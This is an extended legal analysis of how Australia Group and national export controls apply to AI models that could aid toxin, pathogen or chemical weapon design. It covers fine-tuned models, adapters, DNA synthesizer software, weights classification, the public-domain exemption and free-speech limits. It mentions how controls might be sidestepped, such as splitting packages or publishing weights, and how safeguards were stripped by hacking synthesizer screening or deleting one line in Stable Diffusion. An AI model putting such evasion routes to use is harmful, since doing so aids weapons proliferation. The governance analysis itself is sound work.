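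That answer could be reversed if the company trained the model further on listed toxins before sending the file. It could also be reversed if the company added a package of settings and instructions for designing variants of one toxin, though the package itself might then be the controlled technology. If the customer does the extra training in Brazil, the British company has still exported only the broad model. The company might need a licence on other grounds if it knew the customer was working on a weapon.

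The clearest candidate for control is a model fine-tuned on data about one listed toxin. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Suppose the company started with a broad protein model and fine-tuned it on its own unpublished measurements of how variants of the toxin behave. The resulting model is specific and directly associated with a listed item. If it helps a user design or produce the toxin, it serves development or production, and a user who couldn't get its results elsewhere may well need them. It probably also passes the "required" test, because the added training distinguishes it from a model that can't do this.

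However, whether the model is controlled depends on what it helps users do, not only on the subject of its data. If the company's measurements show which antibodies neutralise the toxin, the model helps to develop a treatment, which is not a listed item. The model is still associated with the toxin, but it does not serve the toxin's development, production or use. That would change if tests showed that a user could use the same predictions to design the toxin itself.

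The company could also split up this export, which it couldn't do with a general model. Developers often save the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file of changes to the original weights. A customer who already has the original model needs only the adapter. The adapter would then be the required portion, and the original could go to Brazil without a licence. The training data is even easier to classify, because unpublished tables of measurements about producing a listed toxin are technical data in the ordinary sense, whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

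The last case is a generative chemistry model, which proposes new molecules with properties the user specifies. Drug companies use such models to look for medicines. As with protein design, this work fits the word "development", but the model is not specific to any controlled chemical, and most of the molecules it proposes have nothing to do with weapons. It therefore fails both tests in its ordinary form.

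Toxicity data in the training set would not be enough to change that, because drug companies need to recognise harmful molecules to reject them. The company would have a much weaker case if it had tuned the model to favour the effects of a known nerve agent, or had trained it on unpublished ways of producing a precursor on the Group's list. A link to a listed precursor is easier to establish than a link to a warfare agent, because the list names each precursor, whereas it must first be settled what counts as a warfare agent.

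### New agents that no list names

The biological list ties its technology controls to "AG-controlled pathogens and toxins". If a protein design model produces a toxin that has never existed in nature, this wording does not cover information about how to make it, however dangerous the toxin is. The Biological Weapons Convention would still ban the toxin as a weapon, but a licensing official would not normally see the export because the company would have no listed item to declare.

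National definitions narrow this gap somewhat because they can cover altered versions of listed agents. The UK government defines microorganisms as including those that are "enhanced or modified", and toxins as toxins "no matter how produced". A listed bacterium with a few changed genes should therefore remain on the list, as should a listed toxin made from an AI-designed sequence. Agents further from anything in nature are harder to classify. Sandbrink thought that design tools might be able to encode the structure of a known toxin in a substantially different genetic sequence. If an exporter called the result a new protein and a regulator called it the known toxin, neither could prove it from a list of names.

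Sandbrink also expected new agents to interest governments in particular. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, partly because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. AI tools that made agents more predictable could remove some of those drawbacks. If that is right, the gap in the biological list would matter most for state programmes, which have the laboratories to use a new design.

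The chemical list has different wording and ties technology to "CW agents" (chemical warfare agents) as well as to the precursors and equipment that the Australia Group controls. The Group does not define CW agents. On a broad reading, the phrase covers any chemical that someone develops as a weapon, including one that an AI model has newly proposed. The Group describes the precursors and equipment, but not the agents, as "AG-controlled", which suggests that the agents don't have to be on one of its lists. The chemical list also has a note against transferring whole plants designed to produce "any CW agent".

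A simpler explanation for the missing words is that the Group publishes a list of precursors but no list of chemical warfare agents, so "AG-controlled" would have nothing to refer to. The phrase "chemical warfare agents" may mean only the agents that militaries already know, such as sarin and mustard gas. The broad reading fits the Chemical Weapons Convention better, because the treaty also defines weapons by purpose, but it would be hard to apply at the design stage. A drug company's model may generate thousands of molecules, and none is a warfare agent until someone intends to use it as one. In practice, the phrase would cover a model for designing new agents mainly when there was other evidence that its developer or buyer wanted a weapon.

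The broad reading might also make little difference to an exporter in Britain or the EU, because the dual-use lists there control technology only for goods in their own categories. No technology counts as required for a new agent that appears in none of those categories, whatever the Group meant by "CW agents". Military lists may fill part of the gap. The UK's military schedule defines "biological agents" as pathogens or toxins "selected or modified" to produce casualties, among other harms. That definition does not depend on an agent's name, so it could cover a newly designed toxin if someone had adapted it as a weapon. As SIPRI explains, military lists have their own entry for technology. A model built to design such a toxin might come under that entry, but a model built to design vaccines would not, even if it could produce the same sequence.

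### General models that contain sensitive knowledge

The Group has a rule for controlled parts inside uncontrolled products. Without it, an exporter could avoid needing a licence for a listed pump by shipping it inside an unlisted machine for the buyer to remove. Under a note in the chemical equipment list, governments should prevent this where the controlled part is the "principal element" of the product and the buyer can feasibly remove it or use it for something else. In judging whether a part is the principal element, governments weigh its quantity, its value, the technological know-how involved and any other special circumstances.

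The rule's wording makes it difficult to apply to a general language model by treating the model as the uncontrolled product and the information it contains about a listed toxin as the controlled part. The rule appears in a note in the part of the chemical list that covers manufacturing facilities and equipment, and the biological equipment list has no equivalent. The UK's version covers its whole dual-use list but applies only to "goods", a term the list uses separately from software and technology.

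Even if officials applied the rule by analogy, a general model would probably escape control. Its knowledge of one toxin is a tiny part of what it has learned and adds almost nothing to its price. For computers, the UK government treats a component as the principal element if its replacement value is more than 35 per cent of the system's total value. No plausible valuation would put the toxin knowledge in a general model near that share. The know-how factor could favour control if the knowledge were rare, and so could evidence that the customer wanted the model only for that knowledge. The buyer also couldn't remove the knowledge as one removes a pump, but could use it by asking questions.

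The principal-element rule fits an adapter better. Suppose the British company combines a toxin adapter with a general model and sells them as one product. The adapter may be small, but it is likely to be the reason for the purchase, and a buyer who has the original weights could work out the changes by comparing the two files. But an official would not need the rule if the adapter passes the "required" test on its own, because it would then remain controlled technology inside the larger file.

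Unlike the rule for goods, the technology controls do not exempt a controlled document because it makes up only a small part of a shipment. If a manufacturer puts one unpublished drawing of a fermenter's seals into an archive of ten thousand unrelated documents, it still needs a licence to send that drawing to Brazil. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model contained controlled technology could not excuse the export on the grounds that the technology was only a small part of the model. Officials would have to show that the model contained the technology, for example by prompting it to reproduce a confidential manual from its training data and comparing the output with the original. That would be hard to do for a model trained on public text, but it could be easy for one that a toxin manufacturer had trained on its own production records.

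## When AI design tools count as controlled software

Most AI design tools, however capable, are not controlled software under the Australia Group's text. The Group controls software, unlike technology, only where an entry names it, and only the entries for DNA synthesizers and toxic gas monitors do. An AI tool can fall under either entry only if its developer made it for such a machine.

### The entries that name software

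The software controls do not cover programs for running fermenters, even though the fermenter entry covers process control units that can regulate two or more conditions at once, such as temperature and acidity.

The Australia Group's chemical controls include "dedicated software" for toxic gas monitors. A monitor is listed if it is designed to run continuously and can detect chemical warfare agents or listed precursors at concentrations below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. It is also listed if it is designed to detect substances that inhibit cholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents block.

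The Group does not define "dedicated", but the word most naturally means software made only for these monitors. That could include a small neural network that a manufacturer trains to tell a nerve agent from diesel fumes in the signals of its own listed monitor. If the network counts as software, the manufacturer needs a licence to send it to a customer in Brazil. This entry does not cover a generative chemistry model that can propose new toxic molecules, because that model is not dedicated to any monitor.

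In 2024, participants agreed to control automated and partly automated peptide synthesizers that can make at least 1 millimole of peptide in their largest compatible vessels, but they listed no software for these machines. A vendor would therefore not need a software licence to export a program that designs peptides and runs such a machine, but would need one for a comparable DNA synthesizer program. Participants probably left software out deliberately, since they had listed it for DNA synthesizers three years earlier.

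Exporters can easily miss the DNA software entry. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), a guide for governments applying the lists, states that no biological equipment entry mentions software. The handbook reprints the June 2022 version of the list, which lacks the software wording. The Australia Group's own November 2022 list includes that wording and takes precedence, because the handbook is not an official Group publication.

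### How the DNA software entry came about

The entry originated in the United States. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, US agencies identify emerging technologies that may need export controls, and the Secretary of State must propose them to the relevant international regimes. In November 2020 BIS proposed a control on software for DNA synthesizers, which were already on the Group's list. According to the final rule (Federal Register, 2021), BIS was concerned that someone could use the software to run a listed machine and make pathogens or toxins without first acquiring a listed organism or genetic element.

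The Australia Group made the decision at a virtual Implementation Meeting in May 2021. Participants then adopted it by "silence procedure", under which a provisionally accepted measure passes unless a participant objects by a set date. The decision became final on 6 August, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands controls On Exports Of Software* (2021). The American rule, which created entry 2D352, took effect on 5 October 2021, 11 months after the US proposal. For peptide synthesizers, 20 months passed between the proposed and final rules.

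One of the four respondents to the American proposal argued that the 2018 Act allowed BIS to use this process only for emerging "technology", which US regulations define separately from software. BIS replied that the Act's term "technologies" also covers goods and software. On that reading, US officials can identify an AI model as an emerging technology without first deciding whether its weights are software or technology as the regulations define them.

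BIS expected the new entry to affect few exporters. It estimated that the rule would lead to 15 licence applications, at a total cost of $230 in paperwork.

### What the DNA software entry requires

The entry covers software that is both "designed for" a listed nucleic acid synthesizer or assembler and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

The first condition depends on which machines are on the list. Under the Australia Group's 2025 list, a machine must be at least partly automated and designed to make continuous strands longer than 500 bases, the chemical letters of DNA. In November 2022 the threshold was 1,500 bases, with an error rate below 5 per cent. When participants changed the threshold, they also widened the software control, although its wording stayed the same.

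Many DNA synthesizers can make strands of only 20 to 200 bases, according to the United States Government's handbook. Software for these synthesizers is not on the list. Separate machines called assemblers can join short strands into longer ones. The 2025 list describes the controlled machines as "synthesizers or synthesizers and assemblers", so a machine that only joins strands made elsewhere, and the software for it, may no longer be on the list.

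"Designed for" makes the developer's purpose relevant. A program that a synthesizer maker wrote for its own listed machine meets this condition, but a general program that produces a file the machine can read probably does not. "Designed for" may be slightly broader than the US proposal's wording, "for the operation of", because it could include a program that prepares sequences for a particular machine without operating the machine.

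The second condition depends on what the software can do. One respondent objected that "capable of" could catch software whose developer never intended the controlled function and might not know about it. BIS answered that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been far too narrow. The entry therefore makes no distinction between dangerous and harmless sequences, and a program that designs and builds an insulin gene meets the second condition just as one that designs and builds a toxin gene does.

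The equipment list does not define "functional genetic elements". The Group's pathogen list includes chromosomes, genomes and plasmids (small, usually circular pieces of DNA) among genetic elements, and "functional" presumably means that the DNA does something in a cell. "Building" is harder to interpret, because a program can't make a molecule by itself. It most likely means directing a machine to make one, since putting a sequence together on a screen is almost the same as "designing" it.

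### A design model, a vendor's package and a laboratory agent

A stand-alone protein design model fails the first condition. ProteinMPNN, for example, proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into a shape the user supplies. Its developers did not design it for a listed synthesizer, and someone must translate its output into a DNA sequence before a machine can make the gene. A genome design model comes closer because it writes DNA sequences directly. But if it only returns a file that the user can send to any DNA supplier, it is not designed for a listed machine and does not build anything.

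This leaves part of the original American concern unaddressed. BIS wanted to stop people from using software to get around controls on listed organisms and genetic elements. Sandbrink also expected design tools to weaken both those controls and the screening in which DNA suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences. A stand-alone model could contribute to both problems without falling under the software entry.

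A synthesizer vendor's own design software is the clearest case for control. Suppose an American vendor sells a program that lets a customer choose or modify a gene, divides the sequence into pieces the synthesizer can make, and runs the synthesizer. If the synthesizer is on the list, the program meets both conditions. It would still meet them with an added AI model that suggests better sequences.

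The vendor might try to avoid the control by splitting the package into one program that designs genes and another that runs the synthesizer, so that neither does both. Officials could reply that the Group defines software as a "collection of one or more" programs, so two programs that a vendor supplies to work together can be one piece of software. That argument would be much weaker if the customer had bought the design program from an unrelated company.

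An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other programs, could also run a synthesizer. If a company builds an agent to design genes and make them on a particular listed synthesizer, the agent's software meets both conditions, even if the user instructs it in plain English.

A general-purpose agent may be able to design a gene and operate a synthesizer through the vendor's interface, but its developer did not design it for that machine. The only part made for the machine may be a connector, a short program that turns the agent's requests into commands but doesn't design anything itself. If a company sells the agent and connector together for use with a listed synthesizer, officials have a good argument for treating them as one controlled product. If the customer in Brazil writes the connector, or the agent writes it after delivery, the company has exported only the general-purpose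 agent.

One respondent to the American proposal noted that software for benchtop synthesizers can include biosecurity screening to prevent misuse, but warned that people with easy access to the software could hack the machines to bypass the screening. The Group's entry does not exempt software that includes screening, so a vendor still needs a licence for a listed package that has it.

### Whether weights are a program

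The analysis so far has treated an AI model as software, but its weights may not be software. The Group defines a program as a sequence of instructions, and a weights file by itself fits that description poorly because it contains numbers but usually no instructions for using them. The inference code supplies those instructions and is plainly a program.

British courts have faced a similar question in patent law, which does not allow patents for computer programs "as such". The company Emotional Perception sought a patent for a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other files. CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top* reports that the High Court distinguished the trained network from the program used to train it. The court considered that the trained network applied its weights without relying on instructions and was not a program. Mondaq's *Emotional perception the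 UK courts catch up to the EPO* reports that the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that the weights and biases (further numbers learned in training) were a program.

In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court also treated a neural network as a program, which it defined as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), a summary of the judgment, adds that the law should not distinguish between instructions created by a computer and those written by a person. Freezing the weights after training also makes no difference.

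The judgment weakens the argument that weights can't be instructions because no engineer wrote them, but it does not establish that a weights file alone is a program. The court was describing the whole network, including the arrangement of its artificial neurons and the functions they apply, as well as the weights. A package of weights and inference code matches that description much better than a weights file alone.

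Export officials also don't have to follow the court's definition. The judges were deciding what people can patent, and they deliberately included analogue and quantum computers. The Group's definition has a different purpose and refers only to an "electronic computer".

American officials have treated model weights as technology in at least one rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), since rescinded, controlled the weights of certain advanced models. It describes AI models as "software programs" but places the weights in entry 4E091, in the technology part of the Bureau's control list, and calls them "technology". The two descriptions are consistent if the complete model is a program and the weights are information that the program uses.

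On the most natural reading of the Group's text, a weights file alone is recorded data and can be technology if it passes the other tests. When a developer packages weights with inference code, the package is software, though the weights inside may still be technology.

### What the classification changes

Most models need no licence under the Group's lists, whether they are classed as technology or as software. A general language model or a broad protein design model is usually not specific enough to be controlled technology, and no entry names it as software.

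Whether weights are classed as technology or software matters most for a model fine-tuned on unpublished data about making one listed toxin. Its weights are probably controlled if they are technology, but not if they are only software, because no entry names software for designing or producing toxins. Two officials who agree on what the model can do could therefore still disagree on whether it needs a licence.

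A developer should not be able to exploit this by adding inference code and calling the whole package software, because controlled technology stays controlled inside a larger file. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the technology controls by attaching a program to a document.

Treating weights as technology can also take them outside the software entry. Suppose the American vendor has already licensed its DNA design package to a customer in Brazil and later sends new weights as a separate file. If the weights are software, the vendor has to consider whether they are controlled as part of a program designed for a listed machine. If they are only data, officials would have to decide whether they are controlled technology for the machine or its software. The American rule controls technology for the "development" of the listed software, which could cover unpublished design documents for the package.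 It is less clear that the rule covers weights that only improve the finished product.

Technology and software also have different exemptions. The Group's exemptions for basic scientific research and for the minimum information needed for a patent application apply only to its technology controls. A university sending weights from a basic research project might therefore prefer to call them technology, while a company selling a finished program might prefer the exemption for mass-market software.

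### The exemption for mass-market software

The Group does not control software that is generally available to the public. Software meets this test if retailers sell it from stock without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail order, online or by telephone, and if it is designed for users to install without substantial further support from the supplier. Software in the public domain has a separate exemption, so a mass-market program can qualify even if its buyers may not pass on copies.

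Unlisted software is not controlled, so the exemption matters only for the two kinds of software that the entries name. A vendor that supplies its DNA design package only to approved laboratories, and sends an engineer to install it, can't use the exemption. If the vendor sold the package online to anyone and customers installed it themselves, it could be exempt even though it works only with a listed machine.

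The exemption leaves a vendor that checks its customers with more paperwork than one that sells to anybody. It probably exists because a licence requirement does little to stop a foreign buyer from getting a program that anyone can purchase. But the exemption depends on how a company sells its software, which the company can change without making the software any less dangerous.

A program can meet the installation condition even if it is hard to run. An AI design package that needs expensive processors and skilled engineers might still qualify if customers can install it without substantial help from the supplier. A hosted tool fits the exemption poorly, because the customer subscribes to a service and installs little or nothing.

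The mass-market exemption also does not apply to technology. Suppose a company sells weights fine-tuned on unpublished toxin production data to anyone with a credit card, but forbids buyers to share them. If the weights are controlled technology, the company would still need a licence unless another exemption applied, and its ban on sharing would make it hard to argue that the weights are in the public domain.

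## The public-domain exemption and openly released models

The Australia Group exempts technology and software "in the public domain", meaning those made available "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". A developer that needs a licence to send model weights to one customer in Brazil may therefore be free to post the same weights online for anyone to download.

The exemption matters only for models that would otherwise need a licence. Most general language models and broad protein design models don't need one. The most useful test case is again the British company's model, which was fine-tuned on unpublished data about making one listed toxin.

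### What the definition covers

The exemption covers both technology and software, so officials can apply it without deciding which of the two model weights are. It does not cover goods, so a 50-litre fermenter stays on the control list even if it is widely sold.

The Australia Group's public-domain exemption sets no limit on how dangerous the information may be, who may release it, or why. If the British company posted its production records for the toxin alongside the weights, both would be in the public domain. Read literally, the definition even covers weights that a thief has posted. National guidance can be stricter. Imperial College London tells its researchers that the exemption does not cover material released in breach of a statutory prohibition, such as classified documents.

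Under a note to the definition, copyright restrictions do not take anything out of the public domain. A textbook on fermentation is therefore in the public domain for export purposes, even though its publisher can sue anyone who copies it. Without the note, very little recent work would qualify, because copyright stops people from reprinting most books and articles. In copyright law, "public domain" normally describes works that copyright does not protect.

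The exemption covers only what the developer has released, so posting a model's weights does not exempt unpublished training data. If one of the developer's engineers privately explains to a customer how to turn the model's output into a working production process, that advice is technical assistance and needs a licence unless the information in it is also public.

### Four ways to release the toxin model

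In the simplest case, the company puts the weights on a public website and lets anyone copy and share them, so the weights meet the public-domain definition. A customer in Brazil can download them, and a British university can later email them to a colleague there, without a licence under the technology controls.

Many developers release weights under a licence, and its terms can affect whether the weights are in the public domain. A ban on certain uses, such as weapons work, should leave them there because it does not restrict whom people can give the file to. This is less certain if the licence also requires everyone who shares the file to impose the same ban, since that is a condition on dissemination. Free-software licences raise a similar difficulty. The GNU Project, which develops free software, has examined the same definition of "public domain" in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime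 for conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It pointed out that copyright alone does not remove a program from the public domain, but added that no lawyer had checked its interpretation and that it expected governments to clarify the definition.

A ban on redistribution is harder to reconcile with the definition. The company could argue that its ban only repeats what copyright already forbids, as the notice in the front of a textbook does. For weights, that argument depends on whether copyright protects a list of numbers that no person wrote, which is unsettled. If it doesn't, the ban rests on contract alone, and the definition's copyright note doesn't cover it. It would be odd for the weights to lose the exemption on that basis, because anyone could still download the file from the company and the ban would protect almost nothing.

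With a gated download, the company releases the weights only to people it approves, such as researchers at recognised institutions who promise not to pass them on. These weights are not in the public domain. Imperial College London also treats material as outside the exemption if people only have to register to get it. On that reading, asking for a name and email address could bring back the licence requirement, even if the company accepts everyone who fills in the form. American rules are probably more lenient, since they accept subscriptions that are open to anyone.

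Many biosecurity researchers also recommend gating. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) considered 25 ways to reduce misuse of these tools and found seven particularly promising, including structured access, in which the developer controls how people use a model, and checks on customers' identities. A British company that followed this advice with its toxin model would need a licence for its approved researchers in Brazil, but probably would not need one if it dropped the checks and posted the file.

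Suppose the company plans to release the weights in June and privately sends them to a Brazilian co-author in March. Despite the planned release, the company is exporting unpublished technology in March, because nobody else can get the weights yet.

### The months before publication

This timing problem affects academic work as well as companies. According to WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, British officials clarified their position on 2 August 2024. Under the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, research enters the public domain only once it is published and available to the public. A researcher therefore needs a licence to send controlled work overseas for peer review, but no longer needs one after the work is published.

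Responsibility for the licence depends on where the journal is. The University of Cambridge's *Publications and export controls* tells researchers to apply for the licence themselves if they submit controlled work to a foreign journal, even if they only upload it to a server for the publisher to download. If a British journal sends the work to reviewers abroad, the journal is usually the exporter.

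It is less clear whether publishing can itself need a licence. The Group's definition covers information that "has been made available", but when the British company starts uploading its weights to a host abroad, the public can't yet get them. A strict official could treat the upload as an export of controlled technology and apply the exemption only once the weights are public. The Dutch government was similarly strict in 2012, when it required a virologist to get a licence before submitting a paper on H5N1 bird flu to a foreign journal.

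The University of Cambridge rejects that reading for British researchers. It advises that publishing controlled technology in an unrestricted form needs no licence, because publication itself places the technology in the public domain. A preprint needs no licence either, provided the researcher makes it public immediately and does not first send it to a third party abroad. Researchers can also post controlled software on a platform such as GitHub if that is customary in their discipline, but not to pass it to a particular collaborator overseas. Imperial College London warns that publishing to get around export controls might be a crime.

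These conditions come from universities' advice, and neither is in the Group's definition. Under them, the outcome for similar files would depend on who released them and why. An academic laboratory that has always released its protein models could easily show that posting another is customary. A company that has kept every earlier model secret, but posts a model one week after officials refuse it an export licence for Brazil, would find it harder to justify its motives. The UK government does say that it does not aim to "vet publication of scientific papers", and it refers researchers to the protection of academic freedom in section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002.

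### How American law treats published information

The United States avoids much of the timing problem by considering the sender's intent. The current American rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, starts from the same idea as the Group's definition. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and generally falls outside the export regulations, once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. Sending a manuscript, a computer-readable dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to certain people before publication also counts, if the sender intends to make it public once it is accepted. Those people include foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers and researchers doing fundamental research.

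An American laboratory could therefore send the weights of a toxin model to a reviewer in London without a licence, while a British laboratory would need a licence to send the same weights to a reviewer in Boston. The American provision doesn't mention weights, but its phrase "some other representation of knowledge" is broad enough to include them.

The provision suits academic work better than it suits a company preparing to release a model. A commercial testing firm in Brazil that receives unreleased weights from an American company is not a reviewer or co-author, and nobody is deciding whether to accept the weights for publication. The company would therefore probably have to post the weights before sending them to the firm.

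American practice is clearer once weights are on a public site. The 2025 US rule on advanced models excluded published weights because they were already public, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. But Moulange and colleagues noted that the State Department, which licenses exports of arms and military technology, had no equivalent exemption for information posted on the internet. They also found the Commerce Department's definition of "published" unclear and could not say how the controls as a whole applied to biological design tools.

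### Australia's separate offence of publishing

The Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2024) makes it a separate offence to publish controlled military technology without the minister's approval, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. The offence does not apply to technology that is already lawfully public.

According to the Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2015*, Part 1 of the national list covers military and other lethal goods and technologies, and Part 2 covers dual-use ones. AustLII, an online legal information service, explains that the 2015 amendment confined the publication offence to Part 1. The offences came into force on 2 April 2016, according to Mondaq's *Ensure your R&D activities are not criminal activities*.

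Listed toxins and micro-organisms are in Part 2. An Australian company with the toxin model could therefore need a permit to send the weights to Brazil but no approval to publish them. The answer would change if officials concluded that the model was military technology, for example because the company had built it to design toxins as weapons.

The government kept a reserve power over dual-use publications. The minister can order a named person not to publish particular listed technology, from either part of the list, if the minister reasonably believes publication would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. An order can last up to 12 months, and the minister can issue another when it expires. The head of the department can also impose an interim ban of up to 90 days while the minister considers the case.

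This lets Australia stop an unusually dangerous release without vetting every biology paper. However, officials have to learn about the release in advance and know enough about the model to show that its weights are listed technology. A university's grant application may give them months of warning, but they get none if a start-up uploads a file overnight.

### Why governments leave the widest transfer uncontrolled

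The exemption seems to leave the riskier kind of transfer uncontrolled. Suppose British officials refuse to license the toxin model for a laboratory in Brazil because they think a weapons programme might obtain it. If the company then posts the weights publicly, no official reviews that decision, even though it lets anyone download them directly, including that programme and every other one.

The usual defence of the public-domain exemption is that published information cannot be recalled. Once thousands of people have a copy, requiring a licence to share it again burdens honest researchers and stops almost no one else. This is a good reason to exempt weights that are already public, but not to exempt their first release. If anything, it supports more care before release, which is a government's last chance to intervene. Australian law makes this distinction for military technology, requiring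 approval for first publication but not for later sharing.

The scientific defence is stronger because it also applies to a model's first release. Moulange and colleagues say free access to code, data and methods drives modern science by letting other researchers reproduce and check results. Requiring approval for every biological model would also affect many small laboratories. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open protein-folding model, would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices; most academic groups that can afford to train such a model have no export lawyers.

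Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, sometimes easily. Moulange and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter users could disable by deleting one line of code. The case for openness is also weaker for some models. Thousands of laboratories use general protein-folding tools, while few need a model trained on one company's unpublished toxin measurements. A government could require approval for such specialized models without restricting the general tools, although it would have to define the difference between them in advance.

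Some controlled weights might be worth publishing. A model that predicts which changes make a toxin more potent may also help public laboratories recognise dangerous variants. Licensing officials normally assess one buyer at a time, so they have little experience of weighing that benefit against the risk of making the weights available to everyone.

### The exception for printable guns

The United States has already excluded one kind of digital design from its public-domain exemption. In January 2020, the government moved many firearms from the State Department's export controls to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce rules normally exempt anything posted on a public website, so anyone could have removed export controls from the files for a 3D-printed gun by uploading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) made an exception and kept control of certain files "in order to protect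 important U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

A court injunction delayed the change, keeping the files under the State Department's stricter rules until an appeals court's order took effect on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021). Since then, anyone who wants to post a file that falls within the exception has had to deal with the Commerce Department.

As of 13 August 2026, the exception in the eCFR covers only software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), under four specified entries of the control list. The file must be posted online in an electronic format and be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that uses it to make the part. A printed blueprint or an article about gunsmithing remains published information. The latest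 firearms rule, published in July (Federal Register, 2026), deals with silencers and with temporary exports and imports, and its summary lists no change to this exception.

The same section of the regulations also keeps some published encryption software under control unless it meets additional conditions. American officials have therefore kept authority over some posted files in at least two areas, guns and encryption.

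The exception has not ended online distribution. Defense Distributed, the Texas company at the centre of the litigation, still offers gun files through its website, but because of a mix of state and federal rules, it in effect restricts downloads by screening visitors and excluding people outside the United States. An American developer of a controlled model could do the same, although it would be harder to stop its American users from posting copies.

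### Whether the gun precedent fits model weights

The existing exception can't cover weights because it applies only to firearms, but its reasoning partly applies to them. The Bureau singled out files that a machine can execute to make a weapon, so the recipient needs little knowledge of gunsmithing. A computer can likewise execute a model's weights without the user understanding them.

A 3D printer turns the gun file into a gun part, whereas the toxin model produces a sequence or a prediction, and the user still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to make anything physical. The closest biological counterpart to a gun file would be a finished sequence in a format that a DNA synthesizer can read, and even that would yield only DNA. Weights are at least one step further from a physical product. They are more like a program for designing guns than a file for printing one, and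 the American exception does not mention general design programs.

A gun file also has only one purpose. Removing a broad protein model's weights from the exemption would burden legitimate users much more, because the model has many uses. A government could reduce that burden by removing only models fine-tuned on a listed toxin or pathogen. The gun precedent fits those models reasonably well, because fine-tuning gives them a narrow function.

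A printed pistol can kill a few people, while a biological weapon might kill many more. This favours an exception for weights, because a government could justify acting against a file that is further from the finished weapon. It would still have to show that the model makes a real difference to someone trying to build a biological weapon.

An exception would also have a limited effect. It would only stop publication from ending a control that already applies, so it would not affect most general language models, which are not controlled. If only one country adopted the exception, a developer elsewhere could still publish a similar model. The Australia Group could reduce that gap by changing its own definition, but that would not bind China, where developers release many open-weight models.

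### Free speech and the limits of an American rule

In the United States, a rule against publishing model weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A file posted online reaches Americans as well as foreigners, so an export rule that blocks the posting restricts communication within the country too.

New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute printable-gun files to people in the state who were not licensed manufacturers, and Defense Distributed sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, accepted that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It upheld the dismissal of the case because the company had not given enough facts about its files. These ranged from plain-text documents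 about gun laws to files ready for a printer, and the complaint did not identify the type of each technical file.

The ruling concerned a state criminal law and did not test the federal export exception. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), it improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, depending on how expressive judges find the code. To benefit from the ruling, an AI developer would have to explain what its model's weights express, and to whom.

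Several lawyers doubt that the First Amendment gives a general right to distribute model weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to convey ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights or can read them, so they will almost never be anyone's expression.

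The opposing argument concerns the free-speech rights of developers and users. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive a model's outputs, whatever their source, and the choices a developer makes about training data, alignment and guardrails. He compares those choices to the editorial judgment that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media companies. Paradis (2024) also thinks that laws aimed at AI models raise urgent free-speech questions, at least for large language models.

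A toxin design model, which produces sequences and predictions, looks more like the purely functional code in the New Jersey ruling than a language model does. A language model produces essays and answers, and its developer shapes how it discusses contested subjects. The toxin model's developer could reply that scientists publish weights so that others can examine and reproduce their findings, and that this is an intended expressive use. That reply is more convincing for a university that posts weights with a paper than for a company that posts them after officials refuse a licence. Even if a court agreed that the First Amendment covered the weights, the government could still try to justify the restriction on security grounds.

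The law could soon change. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026 (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expression. In September the Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A broad ruling for the company would make an exception for weights much harder to defend and could threaten the existing exception for guns.

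The First Amendment binds only American governments, but it could affect the whole Australia Group. The Group changes its definitions by consensus, so the United States could block a narrower exemption that it expected its own courts to strike down. A compromise is possible for technology, because participants already control it only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". Under such a compromise, Britain could require a licence before a developer posted the toxin model's weights, while an American developer remained free to post similar ones.

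## The exemption for basic scientific research

A laboratory that has not yet published its work can't rely on the public-domain exemption, but it may still be exempt from the technology controls if the work is basic scientific research. The Australia Group requires that researchers undertake the work "principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts" and that it be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

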